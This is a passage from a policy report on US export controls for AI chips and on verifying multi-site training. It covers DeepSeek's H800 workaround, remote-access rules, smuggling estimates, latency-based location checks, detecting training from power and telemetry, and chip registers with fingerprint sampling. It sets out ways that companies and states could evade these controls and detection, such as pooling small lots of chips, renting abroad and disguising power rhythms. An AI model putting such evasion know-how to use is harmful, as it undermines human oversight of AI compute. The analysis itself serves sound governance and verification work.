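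The most important destinations are China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The end-user test extends the controls to companies with headquarters or a parent company there, even if the chips go elsewhere.

The United States claims authority over most advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan, because their makers rely on American technology. Morrison Foerster explains that a chip of American origin stays under US export controls even after someone builds it into a foreign server. If a company has sites in Malaysia, Brazil and Japan, American rules can apply to the chips at all three, while each host government can inspect only those on its own territory. The controls do not reach chips that China designs and makes without American technology.

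Export control authority is hard to use once a chip has been exported. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, point out that the seller of a physical chip, unlike a cloud provider, cannot monitor its use or switch it off. They add that controls on physical chips have to be blunt because a buyer could combine many small purchases, even though a few advanced chips in China would not matter much on their own.

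### The bandwidth test of 2022

Under the first American rule, issued in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, which was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

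The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers limited how many servers each token's data could be sent to, and they sent much of the data while the chips were computing. The H800's slower links required extra engineering and used some computing capacity, but DeepSeek still completed a run of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The October 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also introduced a test of performance density (TPP divided by chip area) to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

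Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. Because the rules did not limit bandwidth, Nvidia could give it the same link bandwidth as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second, and faster memory. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. A few months later, the government agreed to let sales resume.

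These limits do little to prevent training across sites, because they apply to links between chips in the same server. In a synchronous run on the three-site version of Colossus, each site sends about 64 Tbit/s to the other two, or about 1 Gbit/s for each of its 67,000 chips. An A800 can send about 1,600 Gbit/s to other chips in its server. Slower links inside the server would hurt tensor and expert parallelism, but developers keep those methods within a site anyway.

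### Controls on networks and memory

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on networking equipment inside servers, and on the bandwidth and latency of a chip's memory. They argue that this could control large-scale training more precisely.

The proposal to limit networking between chips has a mixed record. The 2022 export rule was a version of it, and DeepSeek worked around the limit. A stricter limit would hinder developers more, particularly with mixture-of-experts models, which send large amounts of data between chips. The best argument for the proposal is that pooling sites would not help developers avoid this problem, since every site still needs fast internal links. A government can therefore make scattered hardware less useful by slowing the links inside each site.

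Controlling the links between sites would be much harder because they use ordinary telecommunications equipment, much of which China makes itself. In the three-site example, low-communication training could reduce the bandwidth needed to about 17 Gbit/s per link. No government could deny a large country connections of that speed without cutting off that country's internet traffic.

Controlling memory bandwidth looks more promising, because bandwidth limits how fast a site can generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and that work is easy to move to distant sites. The H20's high memory bandwidth made it well suited to this work despite its low TPP. Slower memory would make such a site less productive wherever it was located, but it would slow pretraining less, because pretraining depends more on arithmetic speed.

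American export controls now cover memory as well as processing power. A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, to the list of controlled goods, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. That makes it harder for Chinese companies to build competitive chips. The more lenient licensing policy of January 2026 for some chips going to China applies only to those below set limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

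### Limits on countries and facilities

Some export controls limit how much computing power can go to one place. Pooling chips across distant sites weakens these limits if they were meant to keep the largest training runs out of certain countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to control chip exports. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes new worldwide licensing requirements, with compliance generally required from 15 May 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies faced few limits, embargoed countries faced near-total refusal, and most countries, in the middle tier, each had a default allowance of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027.

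At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A company that linked full allowances of 50,000 H100s in three countries could do a run of about 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, and each country would still be within its limit. Pooling would not change the number of chips outside the United States and its allies, so it would get around only the limit on the size of a run.

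The rule set different limits for large approved companies. An approved American cloud company could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25% in total outside the United States and its close allies. Linking sites in four countries would defeat the purpose of the 7% limit, but the sites would still count together toward the 25% limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

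Another approach was to approve individual facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let trusted foreign data centres receive advanced chips under a general authorisation. An inspector who approved one building would have learned little about the chips its owner might later connect to it from elsewhere. The November 2026 rule also ended this programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

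The new rule instead requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions, but BIS's summary does not. American companies can still ship to their own sites in the five countries without a licence if they report the shipments each month. They can therefore build a cluster across several of these countries much more easily than a local competitor.

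That exemption may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### Chinese developers in foreign data centres

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not buy. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power was not an export because the customer received no hardware, software or technology.

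The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not expressly mention rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

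News reports describe Chinese companies gaining access to computing power in Southeast Asia. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data for use in a data centre where the engineers' company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. The newspaper later reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

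The engineers with the suitcases moved the whole job to one foreign site, so they needed no fast international link. These reports do not describe a run split between China and another country. Low-communication training would give such companies another option, but they have got around the controls without it.

### The limit on remote access

Under the rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a foreign data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, though at 15,800 TPP each it is closer to 760. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have had about three times the limit if each held eight H100s.

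The limit counts chips across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below it by splitting chips between two connected sites. Suppose an operator has two separate sites in Malaysia, each renting 500 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the operator connects them, their combined 15.8 million TPP counts towards the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if their use changes. The operator could therefore need a new licence after connecting the sites, even if it bought no more chips.

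Which sites count as linked is less clear. In Morrison Foerster's summary, linked sites must both replicate data and share work, while Katten suggests that either is enough. The difference could matter for a training run. Data parallelism meets both conditions, because the sites share the work and each has a copy of the model. A pipeline might fall outside the narrower wording, because each site holds different layers and may replicate very little.

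A customer could also link chips rented from unrelated companies, but the low limit makes this difficult. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 39 such groups. Adding Epoch AI's estimated compute penalty for low-communication training raises the number to more than 90. A determined company might do this with a few suppliers, but finding more than 90 and keeping them all from noticing would be much harder.

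A company can benefit from scattered chips without joining them in one training run. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that Chinese companies might move many smaller computing jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. The November rule leaves some room for this because it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The exemption excludes systems with generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A Chinese social media company could still move a non-generative recommender system to Malaysia and use the chips this frees in China to train a language model.

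### Legal status in December 2026

BIS may not have the authority to restrict remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the rule appears to extend the agency's authority from chip exports to services provided with chips. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. It now maintains that the October 2023 rule already covered chips that data centres abroad use to serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

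The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

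| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Limits on chips by country and company | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| BIS remote-access rule | Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies from abroad | In force; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Clear authority over remote access | Passed by the House only |
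| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse by cloud providers | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Location checks on exported chips | Introduced in May 2025; does not appear to be law |

The November rule seems to leave a gap for data centres inside the United States. A chip that an American cloud company buys and installs there has not been exported, even if a Chinese customer later rents it. The Cloud Security Act, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would address such rentals only through voluntary reports.

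Some companies and governments are also acting on their own. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A customer could stay below half and still rent far more than 760 H100s to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That could reveal hardware in Malaysia, but not whether it is pooled with hardware in Indonesia.

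### How many chips China could combine

Pooling can make smuggled chips more useful because smugglers often deliver them in small lots. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

If all 140,000 were H100s, they could perform about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. If they were divided into eight equal lots that could not work together, each lot could perform only 6 × 10^25. Low-communication training across all eight could deliver the equivalent of about 3.2 × 10^26 after Epoch AI's penalty, or five times as much as a single lot. Extending the same penalty to 140 lots of 1,000 chips suggests a gain of more than 50 times. On these rough figures, pooling matters most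 when the lots are small.

However, the owner of smuggled chips in China could more simply move them all to one site. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a lorry can carry many of them. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all 140,000 would need 210 MW, less than Colossus drew in early 2025. Pooling chips across sites is more useful if they belong to different companies, or if they are in rented data centres abroad and cannot legally be moved to China.

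Smuggled chips are only part of China's supply. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s to China in 2024, when those sales were legal. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The table compares these supplies with a training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4's. It assumes that the chips run for 100 days at 40% utilisation and that all of Huawei's chips are 910Cs, which can do about 780 trillion operations per second.

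| Supply | Chips | Compute in 100 days | Share of a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024, low estimate | 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 6% |
| Smuggled in 2024, median estimate | 140,000 | 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 80% |
| H20s expected in 2024 | 1,000,000 | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 85% |
| Huawei's maximum for 2025 | 200,000 | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 90% |

The last three rows add up to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for more than two such runs. But no developer has all these chips, and their owners need many of them to serve users. If frontier runs have continued to grow fivefold a year, the largest in mid-2026 would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the total. The comparison also leaves out chips from other years, so it is not an estimate of China's current compute.

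Combining the chips in the last three rows would mean training on different designs from two companies, probably in many places. Google has tested Decoupled DiLoCo with two generations of its own chips, which are much easier to combine. China's 2,000 km computing network might provide the links, but the supply of chips is a more basic limit. If Huawei can make 200,000 chips in a year, connecting its customers' data centres does not increase that number.

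The American government may soon try to produce better estimates of China's computing capacity. The proposed China AI Power Report Act would require annual assessments of that capacity and of China's chips and data centres, according to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. Another bill in the same package would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring export-control cases, because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover.

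### Finding a chip by the delay of its signals

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that export controls depend on knowing where chips go after a sale but provide no way to find out. Location verification could supply this information.

A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the time for the round trip, t. The chip can be no farther away than

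d = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of the signal. In ordinary fibre, v is about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond corresponds to 100 km. If the signal might travel by radio or hollow-core fibre, a careful inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 km.

Suppose a company says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. A signal would take 3 ms to make the round trip through a straight fibre. If the real cable is 50% longer and the equipment adds 1 ms, the server measures 5.5 ms. That places the chip within 550 km of Singapore if the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, or within 825 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in China.

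The same measurement cannot show whether the chip is in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, since parts of all three are within 550 km. Servers in several places would narrow the area, but each millisecond of unexplained delay still adds 100 km of uncertainty.

The owner can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove the delay caused by distance. A chip in Beijing therefore cannot appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, unless someone has extracted its key and put the key in a device near the server. A slow reply is less informative, because either distance or network congestion could cause it. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, so the method needs some penalty for failing to reply.

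For a multi-site cluster, the method could produce a list of the chips in each region. It could easily distinguish Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are 1,130 km apart. Distinguishing Google's campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs would be hard, because the 24 km between sites adds only 0.24 ms to a round trip. The method would not show whether the sites were training the same model in either case.

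Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The software may help an honest data centre operator prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on controlled chips within six months of becoming law.

### Whether the controls keep their force

Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls will remain relevant because pooling chips does not reduce the compute a training run needs, and the evidence so far supports this view. Low-communication training even seems to increase that amount. A country with a tenth as many chips as another cannot make up the difference by connecting them.

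Their argument concerns the total number of chips, but the controls also worked by making some chips less useful. Chips smuggled in small lots or rented from several providers were poor substitutes for one large cluster. Pooling reduces that disadvantage, so the same amount of leakage can support a larger training run. It most weakens limits on a single country or facility and has little effect on limits on the total sold or rented to one company.

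Licensing decisions can easily outweigh these effects. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The new policy covers Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's computing speed. About 175,000 H200s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, and a Chinese company that bought them legally could put them all in one building.

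## Detecting and verifying training spread over several sites

Licences and customs records show who bought a chip, but not what it is used for or which other chips it works with. An authority can check a developer's account of a training run from outside, using satellite images and power data, or from inside, using meters, chip records and inspectors. Splitting a run across sites mostly makes the outside methods less effective.

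### What satellite images show

Epoch AI finds AI data centres through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. Its staff then study images, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

Cooling equipment is one of the best clues to a site's power use, because chips turn their electricity into heat and the machinery that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. TechSpot reports that the resulting power estimates can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. If the error can go either way, a site estimated at 300 MW could use anywhere between 150 and 600 MW. A permit or company statement can narrow that range.

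Even a rough estimate can reveal a lot about what a large site could train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. If the true capacity were half as large, the site could still do 11. These figures only describe what the owner could train, and the site might instead spend the month answering users' questions.

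Public databases cover AI data centres unevenly, so a site's absence from one is weak evidence that the site does not exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an initial set of only 13 of the largest American AI data centres, with plans to expand to other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page has since added a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger site in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not publish instructions for interpreting the images themselves, and that SemiAnalysis sells its comparable model instead of publishing it. This makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the work.

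### How visibility falls with the size of a site

Suppose a developer builds a 3 GW cluster from ten 300 MW sites. Each site draws as much power as Colossus did in March 2025 and needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling. Few data centres are that large, so an analyst would probably find all ten.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider much smaller sites. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart think is too little for power use to reveal the site. Their scenario involves a government determined to break a treaty. A company would find secrecy harder because it has shareholders and needs permits.

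Sites can also shrink as chips and algorithms improve, even if no one splits a run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this divides the power needed to train an equally capable model by about 4.8 each year, or 23 over two years. The 20 sites' combined 120 MW would fall to about 5 MW in that time. Two years of ordinary progress therefore shrinks a facility about as much as splitting its cluster among 20 sites.

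As training becomes more efficient, the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of capability will eventually be too small for an authority to detect from outside, even if each developer trains at a single site. Frontier developers have so far used these efficiency gains to train larger models, and their sites have grown.

### Evidence that sites are working together

Finding all ten sites of the 3 GW cluster does not reveal whether they train one model, ten models or none.

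Fibre between sites is evidence that they could work together. An authority could look for permits to dig trenches, leases of existing cable and large orders of optical equipment. However, a few large sites might need only leased fibre, as in the three-site version of Colossus, and fibre has many other uses.

Traffic volume is closer to direct evidence. In a synchronous run across the three sites, each link would carry about 17 petabytes a day in each direction. Few other activities would produce that much traffic day after day. Low-communication training sends about a hundredth as much, which would be much easier to mistake for backups or copies of a dataset. These comparisons come from calculations rather than a detection test.

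Timing could be the best evidence for a synchronous run. Every step waits for the slowest chip at any site, so an overheating server in Ohio should lengthen the steps in Iowa too. If meters at both sites recorded the same rhythm, speeding up and slowing down at the same moments for hours, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The delay between sites would hardly affect the comparison, since a signal's round trip between Chicago and Ashburn took only 21 ms in NVIDIA's test. This too is an inference, but researchers have tested the first part, recognising the rhythm at one site.

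### Recognising training from a facility's power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to recognise synchronous training with a meter on a facility's power supply. The meter belongs to the inspector, so the method does not rely on readings from the operator's equipment.

The method looks for the regular swings in power that synchronous training causes. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues used, computation takes up 55% to 80% of each step, power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange gradients, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users does not produce a regular cycle in the model, because requests of different lengths keep joining and leaving the queue.

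A simple search for one fixed frequency does not work well, as heat, faults and busy network links change the length of the steps during a run. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique for following a drifting signal, called Viterbi tracking, from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Record the power for five minutes and divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
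2. In each frame, measure the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and compare each with the median for that frame.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the chosen signals are as strong as possible, with a penalty for jumping from one frequency to another.
4. Average the result over the frames and report training if it exceeds a threshold.

The score is

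V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of frames, k_j the number of the frequency chosen in frame j, and L the logarithm of that signal's strength relative to the median. A real training rhythm gets a high score because it is strong in every frame and moves slowly. Random noise may be strong in one frame, but following it to the next usually requires a costly jump.

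In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, the tracker recognised at least 96% of the five-minute recordings that contained a large training run. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without such a run would cause a false alarm. The better of their two fixed-frequency tests recognised 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted substantially. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough, provided each reading averages over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

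A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a single recording to justify an accusation. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent facility would set off about three alarms every day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings from a whole day and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days with no large training run. Against the most effective evasion strategy they tried, this test still caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, training with that strategy took 93% more compute to reach the same model quality.

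These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a working data centre. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of the power used to serve users and have not checked it against real recordings. Other repetitive work can also produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

The steps in the largest runs may be slower than the ones Kimpson and colleagues simulated. Their search covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while Salpekar and colleagues reported a typical step of 20 seconds at Meta, and Epoch AI's 10 GW design allows 4.8 seconds. The search can include slower steps if the frames are longer, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. Observing 300 steps takes five minutes if each lasts one second and 100 minutes if each lasts 20 seconds, which is still a small part of a run that lasts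 for months.

For a multi-site cluster, the main limitation is that the method cannot identify which run a signal belongs to or how large that run is. Even if meters at all ten 300 MW sites correctly detected training, the authority would not know whether the sites were hosting ten permitted runs or one that needed approval. Comparing the timing between sites might settle the question, but nobody has tried that here.

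### Telemetry from the chips

An authority with access to the chips can use much more detailed readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Software can collect them once a second without slowing the work or revealing the customer's code, data or model.

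Researchers recorded about 1,400 jobs on nine types of chip and trained a program to distinguish training jobs from all others. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. Its accuracy averaged 95% against new kinds of disguise, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% would be a nuisance in a large fleet. If 100,000 chips in servers of eight were all serving users, the program would wrongly flag about 380 of the 12,500 servers at any one time. A large training run should still stand out, because thousands of servers would trigger the alarm together for weeks.

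The largest machines in these experiments had eight chips, so the results are evidence about recognising training on a server, not about connecting servers at different sites. They still fill a gap in Seferis and Fist's plan for finding runs split between cloud companies, because the plan assumes that each company can recognise training on its own hardware.

A cloud company that monitors a customer can trust measurements from its own servers, but a regulator that monitors the cloud company cannot trust them, because the company controls the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would then need protection against tampering.

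### Low-communication training and reinforcement learning

Neither study tested training that spans several sites, so the entries marked "probably" in this table are inferences from how the methods work.

| Evidence | Synchronous run | Low-communication run | Site that only writes attempts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm in one site's power | Present in simulation | Probably present | Probably absent |
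| The same rhythm at several sites | Probably present | Probably absent | Probably absent |
| Chip telemetry | Recognised on up to eight chips | Probably recognised | Probably mistaken for serving users |

In low-communication training, the chips within a site usually still combine their gradients at every step, so a meter there should record a rhythm much like that of an ordinary run. But the sites no longer synchronize at every step, so their rhythms can drift apart. If one site holds several of Decoupled DiLoCo's learners, each running at its own pace, the meter might record several weaker rhythms. An authority could probably still tell that each site was training, but it would lose the best evidence that the sites were training together.

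Sites that generate attempts at reinforcement learning tasks are a bigger problem. They run a finished version of the model to produce text, as sites serving users do, and the methods in both studies are designed to treat that activity as innocent. In INTELLECT-2, about 80% of the compute went into generating attempts, so the methods might classify only the remaining 20% as training, even though the developer wasn't trying to hide anything.

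### Counting chips instead of sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend that international inspectors concentrate on tracking chips and treat data centres as secondary evidence. A search for facilities above 10 MW would miss all 20 of the 6 MW sites in their example, but a chip register would list the 100,000 H100s wherever the owner put them.

Tracking chips is also more practical than inspecting every medium-sized data centre, because chips come from a small number of factories. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity used by data centres, so inspectors who visited them all would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips. Some of those buildings would hold a government's classified networks.

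Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a chip register could work. Monitors at the factories would count the chips, and each company that cuts, packages or transports them would be responsible for any that go missing while in its care. When a chip reaches its buyer, the register would link its serial number to the buyer, who would report any later sale or loss. Nobody operates such a register worldwide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as achievable in the near term and notes that governments can already search customs data for suspicious flows of chips.

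Owners would also have to explain how they use their chips, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner records every job, inspectors check a selection of the records, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a company has 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29% of the company's total over 100 days. If inspectors can account for 80% of that total, the company cannot have done the run alone. But ten such companies, each with only 3% of its chip-days unexplained, would together have 3 million unexplained chip-days, just enough for the run. The authority therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-days of all owners, as it does with the records of several cloud providers.

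### Sampling chips for traces of a run

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, at times the owner cannot predict. Inspectors would later draw their sample from the register, check those chips for tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would then have to produce records of the training run that led to each fingerprint.

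If a run uses n of an owner's C chips for t days, and each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, the chance that s inspections find at least one is

P = 1 − [1 − (n/C) × (1 − e^(−f × t))]^s

The first factor inside the brackets, n/C, is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The second is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint during the run.

A fingerprint saved before a model passes the compute limit cannot show that the run broke it, so Shavit's guarantee is for runs of at least twice the limit, and only fingerprints from the second half count. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, about 38,600 H100s running at full speed can complete that half in 30 days. For an owner with a million H100s, that is 3.9% of the stock. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used will save at least one during those 30 days. Inspecting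 one of the owner's chips at random therefore has a 3.7% probability of finding the run, and 62 such inspections have a 90% probability.

The formula depends only on how many chips took part and for how long, not on the number of sites. Shavit states that the scheme also covers chips in several data centres or with several cloud providers.

Using more chips does not help the owner avoid detection either. If the developer uses twice as many chips for half as long, the run takes the same number of chip-days and still leaves about 116,000 fingerprints, but they are spread over more chips, with fewer duplicates on each. The share of chips that took part rises to 7.7%, and 78% of those have at least one fingerprint, so the same 62 inspections find the run with a probability of about 98%. Shavit proves that this holds in general, as long as the register is complete, the chips save fingerprints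 reliably and inspectors draw their sample from all the owner's chips after the run.

A run split among several owners would be harder to find by inspecting just one of them. Shavit addresses this by treating all the chips in the world as one stock. With ten million H100s, finding the same run would take about 7,600 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that one person could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so eight inspectors would be enough. A limit near 10^25 FLOP, with chips three times as fast, would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock, and ten million may now be too low, as Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s.

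Fingerprints could also provide the missing evidence of joint work. If chips in Ohio and Iowa held fingerprints that matched the records of the same run, the authority would know that the two sites had trained the same model. This method might even work for a site that only generated attempts, because that site also holds a copy of the weights.

Checking the records is the least developed part of the scheme. Inspectors would repeat short sections of the training on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results, but Shavit leaves open how to make this procedure both affordable and hard to fool. Low-communication training would probably complicate the checks. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the result depends on which updates arrived in time, so the records would have to include the timing of each exchange as well as the data and settings.

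### Where a count of chips falls short

Searching for sites fails when the sites are small, and counting chips instead requires a complete register. If smugglers delivered 140,000 H100s to China in 2024, which is the middle estimate, those chips could have done the 30-day stretch in the example more than three times over. Sampling from the register would not find them, nor would it find the chips that Huawei makes if China does not take part.

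Chips that predate the scheme are another gap. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. The share of the world's computing power that comes from chips without these features will fall only once manufacturers start building them into new chips. Location checks like those proposed for export controls could help keep the register accurate, but mainly for newer chips.

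Inspectors and informants can make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Twenty sites need more visits than one, so dispersion makes inspection more expensive, but the method can still work as long as the inspectors know about all 20.

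The engineers who schedule a multi-site training run know which sites take part, so whistleblowers can supply information that outside evidence mostly lacks. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for verifying a wide range of claims. Both methods are probably much more dependable in a company whose staff can change jobs and talk to a regulator than in a secret government programme.

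### Verifying an international agreement

Under a treaty that limits the size of training runs, inspectors need a size threshold below which they can ignore a facility. Scher and Thiergart explain that distributed training lowers it. If a prohibited run needed 100,000 H100s in one place, inspectors could ignore any site with fewer. Once 20 sites with 5,000 each can do the same run together, inspectors have to watch those sites too. This is consistent with Rahman's finding about limits on site size.

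Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept the extra compute required, and give the example of a 30% penalty for the 20-site version. Epoch AI's estimate for low-communication training implies a larger penalty, with 20 copies needing about 1.8 times the compute. A state that badly wanted the model might well accept that too. The penalty makes such a programme slower and larger, which gives inspectors more to find, but it is not a reason to ignore small sites. Scher later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, whose limit of 16 H100s takes this reasoning much further.

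One of the more promising proposals would let small groups of chips serve users but make it inefficient for the groups to train a model together. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and a very slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry users' text, which needs little bandwidth, but would slow the exchange of gradients, which needs a lot. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

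Low-communication training has made it harder to choose a speed limit for the connection between a group of chips and the outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions an American proposal to set the limit at one gigabyte per second, or 8 Gbit/s, but Google's 12-billion-parameter training run across four regions needed only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. A limit that stopped such a run would have to be much lower, and the groups could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because that mostly involves sending text.

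*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists those that matter most for multi-site runs. Its last column is inferred from the evidence on distributed training.

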